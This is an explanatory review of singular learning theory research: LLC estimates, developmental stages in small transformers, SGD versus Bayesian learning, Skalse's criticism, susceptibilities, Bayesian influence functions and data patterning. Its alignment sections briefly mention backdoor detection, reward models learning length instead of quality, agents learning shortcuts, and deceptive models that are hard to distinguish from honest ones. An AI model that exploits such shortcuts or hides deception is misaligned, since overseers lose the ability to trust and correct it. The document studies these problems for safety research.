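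During this time, the network continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than the usual training inputs. Many of the parameters that rescale signals between its layers shrank towards zero, although the training procedure did not explicitly reward small parameters. Some attention heads began to attend to the same positions whatever the input contained. One would expect these changes to make the network more degenerate and so lower the LLC.

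The fall was probably not due to sampling noise. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, about a third of the fall in the third stage (12.3) and much less than the fall in the fourth (44.1). They are more cautious about what caused the fall, because their arguments strictly apply only if the parameters reach exactly zero, and other changes may have contributed.

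These two stages support the LLC as a measuring tool but are awkward for the theory behind it. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner should prefer a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC at any number of examples, unless the constant terms outweigh this. It would have little reason to adopt the more complex solution first and simplify it later. Chen and colleagues had identified this kind of change as the main obstacle to their hypothesis, and it occurred in one stage of the language model and two of the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that it may come from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training.

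It doesn't refute the hypothesis outright, because the hypothesis was about jumps between distinct solutions, and a network that slowly simplifies over 194,000 steps may be doing something else. If so, these stages aren't phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, and finding them doesn't confirm the original prediction.

### Single heads and single datasets

An LLC for the whole network shows that something has changed but not where. To address this, George Wang and colleagues introduced two restricted versions of the measure in a 2024 study of attention heads, later published at a major machine learning conference. For the first, they disturbed only the parameters of one component, such as a single attention head, and kept the rest of the network fixed. For the second, they measured the loss on one type of data, such as computer code, instead of on all the training text. Combining the two gives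 an estimate of how much a particular head matters for a particular kind of text.

They applied these to a language model with 3 million parameters. Timaeus summarised three findings in its 2024 application:

- The heads became different from one another during training, and the LLCs restricted to single heads tracked this.
- Some induction heads were partly specialised for code, which showed up in the LLC restricted to code.
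- In every attention head, the LLC restricted to particular data first rose and then fell. Timaeus compared this to critical periods, a pattern that other researchers had described in neural networks.

Timaeus presents these findings as discoveries, and its summary doesn't suggest that anyone had predicted them. The first could have turned out differently, since heads with clearly different functions might have produced the same curves, and the restricted LLC would then have been of little use for telling them apart. The third is harder to count in the theory's favour, because a measure that rises and then falls fits the idea that complexity grows steadily no better than the regression network's results did.

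Researchers can already recognise induction heads without the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues did so by giving the model random sequences with a repeated fragment and measuring which tokens each head attended to. The specialisation for code is more interesting, since that test doesn't involve code. A simpler check would be to switch off one head at a time and measure how much worse the model gets at code. If this gave the same answer, the restricted LLC would add little for that purpose. Timaeus says that in its experience the LLC and its variants often reveal information not obvious from the loss or other metrics alone, which is plausible given the regression results.

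This work also partly sorts the parameters by showing which heads are changing at a given time, but it doesn't separate the parameters that jump from those that cause the jump.

### A general solution that the network abandoned

The fourth study most closely matches the picture of two competing solutions. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a similar regression problem. Each hidden rule, or task, consisted of eight numbers, and each series contained 16 examples. This time the researchers drew the tasks from a fixed list, varying its length from 1 to 32,768 across runs, except in one run where they used a fresh task every time.

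A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the list, check how well each task fits the examples so far, and average the tasks' predictions, giving the most weight to the tasks that fit best. Or it can ignore the list and work out the rule from the examples alone, using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Memorising gives the lowest possible error on tasks from the list. Ridge regression is slightly worse on those tasks, but it also works on new ones.

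With lists of intermediate length, the networks first behaved much like ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation, and their error on new tasks fell and later rose. Panwar and colleagues had reported this effect in 2024, so Carroll and colleagues did not predict it. They repeated the experiment and studied it in more detail. They recorded each network's predictions at many points in its run, using 512 series from a task that every list contained, and reduced the records from all the runs to a two-dimensional map. On the map, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression on the way to memorisation, and they bent further with longer lists. The map's two dimensions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

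The explanation uses the same trade-off as the free energy formula. Ridge regression is simpler but has a slightly higher loss, so it is favoured early in training. Memorisation is favoured later, when its lower loss matters more. This would also explain the effect of the list's length. A longer list leaves more to memorise and less to gain from memorising it, because the best predictions for a very long list are almost the same as those of ridge regression. The switch should therefore come later, and beyond some length it may not happen during a training run.

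Panwar and colleagues had already suggested that a preference for simplicity might explain why ridge regression appears first, and it was unsurprising that a more accurate solution should eventually replace it. Carroll and colleagues combined these two ideas and tested the explanation by estimating the LLCs of the competing solutions. They report that the results support the explanation, which would have been wrong if ridge regression had turned out to have the higher LLC.

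That measurement is essential because the free energy formula could allow a network to generalise first or memorise first, depending on which solution is simpler. In an effect called grokking, for example, a network first memorises its training examples and only later finds a general solution, which is the reverse of what happened here. Without an independent measure of complexity, anyone could call whichever solution came first the simpler one and claim that the theory had predicted it. The LLC prevents this, provided that the estimates are good enough to rank the two solutions.

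A researcher could notice the effect without the LLC by testing the network on new tasks during training, as Panwar and colleagues did. The loss on the training tasks would help less, because memorisation improves it. A similar effect in networks that learn to classify has rival explanations. One is that the network learns to use its input faster than it learns to store facts in its parameters. Another is that using the input is more accurate while the network has seen only a few examples of a class, and memory is more accurate later. These explanations describe particular mechanisms, while SLT's is more general and gives less detail about how the network makes the change.

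### From phase transitions to stages

In its first progress report, in early 2024, Timaeus revised the claim that phase transitions dominate training. It wrote that the toy model went through phase transitions, apparently in SLT's sense. The transitions in the two transformers were consistent with SLT but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", so the team had begun to call them developmental stages, a term from biology. Timaeus no longer predicted that all structure would form in such stages, but it still expected that enough of the important structure would.

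Later that year, Timaeus told Manifund that its "larger" models lacked the sharp transitions of smaller ones. These larger models had only 50,000 and 3 million parameters, so the sharp transitions disappeared in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. In early 2024, Timaeus hoped to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year. When it applied to Manifund again, it had limited experience estimating the LLC in the smallest version of GPT-2.

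Timaeus sees the change as a refinement, and there is a reasonable argument for that. Watanabe's phase transitions happen as the number of examples grows, and his theory doesn't predict how many steps of gradient descent they should take. A transition could be abrupt for a Bayesian learner and slow for a network that has to travel from one solution to another. A larger network also learns many things at once, and if each formed in its own small transition, the combined change could look smooth. Hoogland and colleagues have a similar working hypothesis, that parts of the network settle with respect to parts of the data. The LLC also revealed boundaries that were not visible in the loss.

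The claim that stages dominate training can also be seen as weaker than the 2023 proposal. Sharp transitions are easy to look for, and their absence would have counted against that proposal. A stage is only a period between two flat points on a smoothed curve. It can last for 2,000 steps or 194,000, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) can rise or fall during it. Almost any training run would divide into such stages, so being able to divide all of training this way does not show that stages dominate it in any interesting sense. The claim that stage boundaries coincide with important changes in the network could still turn out to be false. The evidence for it is fairly good in the two transformers, but that evidence comes from comparing measurements after the fact.

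The second reading seems closer to the truth about the original prediction. The team expected transitions, found something more gradual, and kept the theory by dropping the requirement that transitions be abrupt. Researchers would have to test separately whether the smooth curves contain many small transitions before the curves could count as evidence for phase transitions. One way would be to show that the LLC for a single head and a single type of data jumps sharply where the whole network's LLC does not.

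### Repeat experiments and outside evidence

The four studies are not independent. Daniel Murfet is an author of all four, and Jesse Hoogland of three. The studies also rely on the same estimator, so a fault in it could affect all of them.

The same team ran the best repeat experiment. The first version of the transformer paper used a single training run for the language model. For a later version, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues trained the model five times from different random starting points. The first four stages appeared every time. The fifth split into two stages in three of the five runs, and the estimates were noisy late in training. In the regression network, all five stages appeared in each of five runs with little variation. The stages are therefore stable in these networks under this method, but these runs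 don't establish whether they would appear in other networks or under other settings.

Groups outside Timaeus and its collaborators have mostly confirmed the phenomena without testing SLT's explanation of them. Panwar and colleagues found the temporary use of ridge regression before Carroll and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained to classify can learn to use the examples in their input and later lose this ability as they start relying on memorised labels. Carroll and colleagues cite other outside work from the same year in which networks learned one solution and then replaced it, including on modular arithmetic and on artificial random sequences. The pattern of early solutions that later disappear therefore seems real and fairly common. None of these findings depends on the LLC, and they would stand even if SLT were the wrong explanation.

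The most relevant outside failure is a measurement problem that Ji and colleagues found with the sampler's usual settings in a large model. It does not overturn the results for the small transformers, because Hoogland and colleagues chose the settings for those models separately and checked them at several points in training. But it means researchers cannot simply apply the same procedure to a much larger model and trust the stages that appear.

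Hoogland reported in August 2026 that the team never built the backdoor detector it had proposed in 2024, but that someone else had independently proposed and completed a similar project, which worked. That project used the Bayesian influence function, which he describes as closely related to the restricted LLC.

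## Does a Bayesian theory apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

On present evidence, the theory applies only in part. Under idealised conditions, noisy gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning, and in some experiments the two mostly favour the same solutions. But nobody has proved that ordinary training follows the free energy formula. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether SLT's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

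### One path through the landscape

Watanabe's theorems describe how a Bayesian distribution over parameter settings changes as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run has one parameter setting at a time and often reuses the same examples. The Bayesian distribution can shift between regions however high the loss is between them. A network has to pass through the parameter settings in between, and engineers often stop training before it settles, so it may never reach the region that the free energy formula favours. In the toy model of superposition, the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon appeared in the Bayesian samples but not in training.

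SLT researchers acknowledge the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones for a Bayesian learner. When a reader asked Liam Carroll about this, he said that the Bayesian distribution finds highly degenerate solutions if they are accurate enough, but wrote "We don't know yet!" about whether SGD does too.

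Murfet distinguishes Bayesian phase transitions from dynamical ones, in which a training path is influenced first by one critical point, where the landscape is level, and then by another. He agreed that the link between the two kinds was not obvious, but thought SLT provided one. In early 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still described the theory as "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD training.

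### When noisy training resembles Bayesian learning

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) pointed out that if the noise from SGD's random batches were equally strong in every direction and at every point in the loss landscape, SGD would sample from a Bayesian distribution at a temperature set by the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed that SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the bouncing approximates the Bayesian distribution near the optimum. But this line of work treats the optimum as a bowl, and according to SLT, a neural network's optimum does not have that shape.

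Researchers still use similar assumptions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the noise changes slowly across the loss landscape. If the batch is the whole dataset, the noise disappears and the temperature is zero. Training then only moves downhill, and the sampling argument no longer describes how it reaches a solution.

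*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) extends the mathematics to degenerate solutions. It covers an idealised SGD with equal noise in all directions and a very small learning rate, starting where the loss is already zero.

One case of his main example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. Near a typical point on the x-axis the loss grows as y², so the LLC is 1/2. Near a typical point on the y-axis it grows as x⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. Without noise, parameters on either axis would stay where they are. But noise keeps moving them slightly off the x-axis, and from there the downhill direction points partly towards the origin. The parameters drift that way, with a pull that grows without limit as they get closer, until they reach the y-axis and stay on it.

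Larsson's results suggest that noise generally moves a learner from less degenerate perfect solutions to more degenerate ones, as SLT requires, but he has not proved that the process converges to the limit he describes. His method also requires a very smooth loss, which excludes networks built from the common units that output zero for any negative input. And he studies a fixed dataset with a shrinking learning rate, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern a growing dataset.

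The same mechanism might explain why the regression network's LLC kept falling after its loss had almost stopped changing, a result that the free energy formula doesn't explain well. A noisy path could reach a low loss first and drift towards degeneracy later. Larsson cites this kind of experiment as his motivation, but his theorems don't cover it because the noise in ordinary training is not equal in all directions.

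### Direct comparisons

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian learning. They trained standard networks many times, with SGD or a variant of it, until the networks made no errors on the training set, and estimated how often training arrived at each function. They then calculated the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign to the same function, given a perfect fit to the training data. A tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases, and the two sets of probabilities correlated well for those functions. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller, second-order effect.

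This is good evidence for a Bayesian view of where training ends, but weaker evidence for SLT. A function's Bayesian probability is the total probability of all the parameter settings that compute it, so the match doesn't establish that the LLC explains why some functions are probable. The comparison also covers only finished networks. Two learners could reach the same final function through quite different intermediate solutions, which are what developmental interpretability studies.

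Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) added the LLC to the comparison in *Almost Bayesian*. They trained many identical networks with SGD on a toy dataset called moons, used SGLD to approximate the Bayesian distribution, and sorted the solutions into clusters. The SGD solutions tended to have low LLCs, as SLT would suggest, but they fell most often in a different cluster from the Bayesian samples.

Their explanation is that SGD can't easily reach every good region. They derived a correction that depends on the LLC and on a length scale that the researcher chooses. With the scale set to 0.5, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). But they chose the scale by checking how well theory and experiment agreed at different values, so the close match partly results from fitting. SGLD also moves through the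 landscape step by step, so it may have missed some of the same regions as SGD.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also measured how far the weights of six language and image models moved over time. Their theory predicts this formula:

distance ∝ t^(s / 2λ)

Here t is time, λ is the LLC, and s is a number describing how quickly SGD explores its surroundings. The fit has an R² of 0.98 in the three language models and about 1 in the three image models. But the researchers calculated s from the slope of the fitted line, so some value of s would have fitted whatever the LLC had been. The result therefore supports a power law but doesn't show that the LLC controls it. The theory also requires that s not exceed λ, which held in all six models. But the LLC cancels out of this condition in the formula, so it only means that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary random motion.

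They acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully cover optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use to train language models. The theory also assumes that training approaches a steady state.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2020 comparison, doesn't think the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning is a significant problem for SLT. His own criticism, published in 2023 as *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, would apply even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners. He published it about six months after attending the Berkeley summit.

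Skalse wants to know why networks find functions that generalise when so many others would fit the training data equally well. His argument has three premises:

1. To explain how a learner generalises, one must understand its inductive bias.
2. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that turns each parameter setting into a function.
3. SLT abstracts away from both.

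He concludes that SLT can't explain generalisation. SLT implies that a Bayesian learner will favour degenerate solutions, but it doesn't follow that these compute the functions people would call simple, or that such functions will predict new data accurately. That depends on how the model represents functions and on what the world is like.

Skalse's example is a learner that fits polynomials. The constant term is the product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is the product of four, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a single parameter. Given the point (1, 1), most people would guess f(x) = 1. He argues that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest LLC, because it leaves the most parameters free to vary.

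The example doesn't quite work. With enough data to tell the functions apart, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to the LLC, whether its parameters multiply to 0 or to 1. So every candidate has an LLC of 5/2, and x⁴ has an advantage only in the smaller logarithmic term.

A simpler learner, f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, does illustrate his point. The constant function f(x) = 1 requires a = 1 and b = 0, and has an LLC of 1. The function x⁴ requires a = 0 and b = 1. Near that solution, the loss grows only as a⁶ in one direction, so the LLC is 2/3 and x⁴ is the simpler function by SLT's measure.

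### What each side conceded

Murfet wasn't sure about the polynomial either, but in the discussion under the post he agreed that one could build a learner with this property. He replied that the LLC measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic complexity.

Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, and some technical assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people actually give them. He conceded that SLT was far from answering this. Its specific results covered only a few simple types of network, and researchers couldn't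 say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

Murfet still saw some progress on the second question, since SLT reduces it to the question of why networks have low LLCs on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant and nontrivial. He also conceded that his example was artificial, that a low LLC is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and that SLT might well explain phase transitions or grokking. They disagreed mostly about which approach was more promising.

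Others disputed the third premise. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the learning coefficient depends on the data, the prior and the parameter-function map together. Skalse's own example relies on this, since he changes the LLC by changing the map. Foré's objection holds against the premise as Skalse worded it. But Skalse can restate the premise to say, as Murfet had already conceded, that SLT's general theorems hold for good and bad maps alike and so can't explain why a network's map is good.

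One commenter sketched how SLT might fill the gap. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four learns from it. The learner can switch off its spare unit in several ways, which makes the solution more degenerate than if the data had required all four. Networks would then be biased toward functions that smaller networks can compute. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small network, which is roughly what he wanted explained.

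Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. He argues that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space, so a random setting that fits the data will probably compute a simple function. Another commenter replied that any simple parameter-function map, including those of polynomial learners that generalise badly, must give little space to very complex functions. Neither account yet explains why neural networks generalise better.

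Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts could mislead readers, and said that people at the Berkeley summit had believed SLT settled the second question. He thought its value, for the moment, lay in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. A year later, in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland blurred the two questions again by saying that SLT "answers some questions around generalization" and describing these as questions about why networks generalise as well as they do.

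### The neural tangent kernel as a precedent

When Adam Gleave explained his scepticism about SLT, he mentioned the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Under their assumptions, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, each parameter has to move only a tiny distance for the network to fit its data. The output then changes in proportion to the parameters, and training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts similar outputs for similar inputs. The theory predicts that training can reach zero loss, and it predicts which function the network will end up computing.

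The measure of similarity, called the kernel, comes from the network's design and its random starting point. In this limit it does not change during training, so the network learns no new features. Real networks do learn features. For example, an image classifier's early layers learn to detect edges. NTK theory exactly described an idealised network that lacked much of what makes deep learning useful.

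SLT doesn't have this defect, since it can compare solutions that represent different numbers of features, such as the pentagon and the hexagon. A Bayesian approach can also describe feature learning in larger networks. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) derives one set of equations that describes both Bayesian inference and the long-run result of training with SGLD.

But SLT shares a more general weakness with NTK theory, because each is exact only in a limit that real networks don't reach, infinite width for NTK theory and infinite data for SLT. Skalse objected to this too, since classical theory already explains why learners generalise when data is unlimited. Murfet replied that only experiments could show how much data was enough, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in the toy model. Vaintrob is less optimistic, and warns in *SLT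 is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that with finite data the errors could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. The toy model had only 18 parameters, so the formula's success there is weak evidence that it would work for networks with billions.

NTK theory was the stronger of the two in one respect, because it described gradient descent directly. Levine gives a safety-relevant example in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to move right instead of fetching the coin. Under certain assumptions, infinite-width theories can predict which of these behaviors a network will learn in a simplified version of the game. For finite-width networks the question is open, even with two hidden units.

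### Measuring a network and predicting its path

The case for SLT combines the claim that the LLC is a useful measurement with the claim that the free energy formula predicts where training goes. The two claims need different evidence.

The first claim doesn't require SGD to be Bayesian, because researchers can estimate the LLC at a parameter setting however the network got there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhood of each point on a training path as if it were one of a Bayesian learner's regions. This lets researchers use SLT's tools without assuming that a Bayesian learner would have taken the same path. To support the claim, researchers need accurate estimates and evidence that the LLC reveals important changes missed by measures that take less compute. In a good test, one team would use the LLC to identify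 when and where a network changed, and another would check by altering parts of the network without seeing the LLC curve.

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but training often slows down near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Levine points out that the volume of parameter settings that do better than the saddle, or almost as well, doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance shrinks, so the definition gives no value there. The estimator still returns a number, which adds to the doubts about estimates from partway through training.

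The second claim needs stronger evidence. Researchers would have to measure the loss and LLC of competing solutions, predict which one training will reach, and then train many networks on different amounts of data. If the formula is right, the share of networks ending in each solution should change near the predicted amount of data. They would also need to vary the learning rate and batch size, which control the noise, and check whether the starting point or a barrier explains the results better.

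Applying the theory to ordinary training would also require a rule for converting training steps into numbers of examples. When Murfet applied it this way in his exchange with Skalse, he allowed for "some hand-waving" in the conversion.

The evidence so far supports the first claim better than the second. The LLC detected changes in the regression network that did not show in the loss, but the formula's most precise prediction failed for SGD.

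Levine suggests starting with deep linear networks, where mathematicians can work out the training path under simplifying assumptions. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, so the loss falls in steps, with a long pause near a saddle before each drop. He asks mathematicians to define a version of the LLC that works at saddles, then prove or refute that it rises with each drop in the loss.

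## What has the research done for alignment?

SLT has given alignment researchers an account of how training could go wrong and three related methods, whose results are mostly in small models. The best practical result came from a team in Melbourne, outside Timaeus, that used one of the methods to detect backdoors in models. Timaeus proposed four safety projects in 2024 and finished none of them as planned.

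### From training data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain how the theory is supposed to help with alignment. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which influences what internal structures form during training. Those structures then determine how the network handles inputs unlike any it has seen. Someone who understood each step could start from the behaviour they wanted and work back to the data that would produce it.

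Developers currently control only the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to learn to "read" a network's structure and to "write" it by choosing that data.

Their main worry is that training may prefer a simple solution nobody intended to the more complex one that developers had in mind. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the unintended solution as long as:

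n / log n < (LLC of intended − LLC of unintended) / (loss of unintended − loss of intended)

This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of regions A and B. If A were the unintended solution, the learner would stay with it for the first 25,350 examples, even though B fits the data better. So developers' data could describe the right behaviour perfectly and the model could still learn a different one.

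More data increases the left side of the formula, which helps rule out shortcuts that fail in training, but it helps much less when those failures are rare. With a million examples, the left side is about 72,000. A shortcut that adds 1 to the loss on one example in 100 would need an LLC about 720 lower than the intended solution's to be preferred. If it fails on only one example in 100,000, it needs an LLC only about 0.7 lower. The terms that the formula leaves out would matter at that size, so the 0.7 isn't reliable as an exact figure, but the required difference is clearly much smaller. If the shortcut never fails in training, more data only strengthens the preference for it.

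Human values are full of exceptions and edge cases, so training data plausibly offers many shortcuts. For example, an agent rewarded for finding cheese that is usually in the corner may learn to go to the corner instead. *Patterning* hypothesizes that a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, may learn that longer answers are better because length is simpler to represent than quality.

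Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ran no experiments. Their main evidence that real training can favour simpler solutions is the regression study by Carroll and colleagues, in which networks approached ridge regression before moving to memorisation. That study supports the mechanism, but the simpler solution there was the one that worked on new tasks. It doesn't show that aligned behaviour is usually more complex than the alternatives, which is a separate assumption and the most important one for safety.

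They also concede that the understanding needed for safety may be intractable. They add that reinforcement learning is a more complicated case, because an agent's actions help determine the data it learns from.

### Susceptibilities

The first of the three methods measures how one part of a network responds to a small change in the data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility describes how it responds to a weak magnetic field.

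Suppose a researcher mixes a little extra computer code into the training text and wants to know how this would affect one attention head. The researcher first defines φ, the rise in loss when only that head's parameters move away from their trained values. The susceptibility, χ, is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the share of code, h, increases from zero:

χ = 1/(nβ) × (change in average φ) / (change in h)

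It would be very expensive to retrain the network for every such change. Baker and colleagues avoid this with a standard result from statistical physics:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL is the difference between the loss on code and the loss on the ordinary text. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The researcher can record both φ and ΔL while SGLD disturbs the head's parameters, so they need only the original network. The average of φ is closely related to the restricted LLC, so χ is roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes with the data.

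Researchers can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token, the word or word fragment that the model must predict. After they subtract each head's average, a negative value suggests the head helps predict the token, because changes that impair the head also make the token less likely, while a positive value suggests the head hinders the prediction.

Baker and colleagues applied this to the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier study of developmental stages. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, measured how all 16 heads responded, and used principal component analysis to look for patterns. The largest pattern, which seemed to reflect where words begin and end, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was much the same for every head.

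The second pattern explained only 1.83 per cent and 0.39 per cent, but it separated the induction heads and the earlier heads that feed them from all the others. The same separation appeared in four models trained from different starting points. This is a good check because an earlier study had already identified those heads in the original model, but it is a rediscovery, and the researchers knew which heads to look for.

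Some evidence suggests that the method finds the same things as better-known tools do in other models. *Patterning* reports that, in a later study, half the clusters of susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched features that sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, had found in a 70-million-parameter one.

### The Bayesian influence function

The next method, the influence function, estimates how a model's loss on one example would change if another example had been given slightly more weight in training. This could help a developer trace a bad answer back to the training data that led to it.

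The classical formula multiplies the slope of the loss on each example by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of the loss landscape's curvatures. In a singular model, some directions have no curvature, so the inverse does not exist. Researchers usually add a small amount to every curvature to make the Hessian invertible, and they need further approximations because the Hessian of a large network is too big to compute.

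Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced all this with another covariance:

BIF = −Cov(loss on example 1, loss on example 2)

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates how training on one example affects a model's loss on another. Researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) to perturb the trained parameters many times, and record the loss on both examples each time. If the two losses rise and fall together, the network probably uses some of the same machinery for both examples, and giving one more weight in training should lower the loss on the other. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

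To test such a method properly, researchers have to change the training data, retrain the model and check the predictions against the results. Kreer and colleagues did this with an image classifier of about 2 million parameters, retraining it on many random subsets of its data. The BIF predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method, and better than two other rivals. It did slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller subsets and slightly worse on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. But EK-FAC was about five times faster. When they fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model, the BIF was less accurate than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

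The BIF's advantage is speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at comparing 400 passages of text with 18 questions and answers. Checking accuracy by retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measured only speed. EK-FAC becomes more attractive when there are many questions, because it does most of its computation at the start.

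The team has acknowledged these limits. An earlier poster, *Bayesian influence functions for scalable data attribution*, reported that EK-FAC still did better as the amount of data grew. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) state that the method scales to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and list how to choose sampling settings as an open question.

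SLT also led Timaeus to predict that the influence of one example on another changes between developmental stages, whereas existing methods treat it as fixed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts sharp peaks in influence at the transitions and sometimes a change of sign, so that an example that helped at one stage may hurt at the next. The researchers found such changes in a toy model and then in language models. This is closer to a risky prediction than most of the earlier work on stages, although the prediction and the tests appeared in the same paper.

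### Patterning

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used susceptibilities in reverse. If χ converts a small change in the data into a change in the network's structure, then its inverse should convert a wanted change in structure into a recipe for the data:

change in data = χ† × wanted change in structure

χ is usually a table with far more columns for data than rows for structures, so it has no ordinary inverse. Its pseudo-inverse, χ†, gives the smallest change in the data that would have the wanted effect.

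In their first experiment, they tried to speed up or prevent the formation of induction heads in the same 3-million-parameter design. They scored tokens on the second pattern that Baker and colleagues had found, and changed how much the strongest induction tokens counted in training. They weighted these tokens at zero, one, two or four times the normal amount, and trained four models at each setting for around 20,000 steps.

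When the tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they had four times their usual weight, the heads formed earlier and worked more strongly, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet plot the change in timing but don't quantify it.

The intervention was not perfectly precise, because removing the induction tokens also changed how the models responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets. Those models also had the highest loss on ordinary text, which is unsurprising because repeated phrases are common and useful to predict.

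The team compared the method with normal training, so it's unclear whether the theory was needed to choose the tokens. A simple search can find induction patterns, which are pairs of tokens that appeared together earlier in the text. In two further experiments, the team chose the changes by hand after looking at a map of susceptibilities, without solving the equation. As expected, collapsing long runs of spaces in the training text disrupted the structure that represented them, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar structure for brackets.

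The second main experiment is a better model of the alignment problem. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(())". Wang and Murfet used training data from other researchers that left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted sequences, so the network has to be tested on those to find out which rule it has learned.

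Wang and Murfet used existing models that had learned each rule to measure how 1,024 training examples affected the LLC of each solution. The examples that made nesting more complex were mostly sequences that would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end. Among those expected to make counting more complex, the most extreme were correctly nested but harder to interpret, so Wang and Murfet focused on incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme, whose bracket counts differed by two. They generated thousands more of each type to make two new datasets, then trained 100 networks on each new dataset and 100 on the original.

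| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing sequences | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Mostly counting, sometimes nesting |
| More sequences that are almost nested | 0.004 | Counting in all 100 networks |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | 0.497 | Nesting more often than before |

This is an impressive result for a small experiment. Wang and Murfet changed how networks behaved on the missing sequences without training on any of them, using only examples where both rules agree. They also measured the LLCs to check whether the method had worked for the reason they gave.

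The theory's predictions held in one case but not in the other. The almost nested sequences raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, as predicted. The sequences with almost equal counts were supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting by more. The networks still moved in the intended direction, but for a different reason than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a theory that describes very small changes. This is likely, since the changes replaced more than a third of the incorrect sequences in one dataset and about two thirds in the other.

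Every network was easy to push towards counting, which most of them learned anyway. Pushing them towards nesting, the rule a developer would presumably want, was harder. It raised average accuracy by 0.187 but still left it below one half.

The method also needed examples of both solutions, so Wang and Murfet compared the susceptibilities of the three models that did best on the missing sequences with those of the three that did worst. To do the same for deception, a developer would need some models known to be honest and others known to be deceptive, but telling them apart is much of the problem. *Patterning* acknowledges that developers would have to specify which structures they want, and that the link between its measurements and safety needs more study.

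### The four projects of 2024

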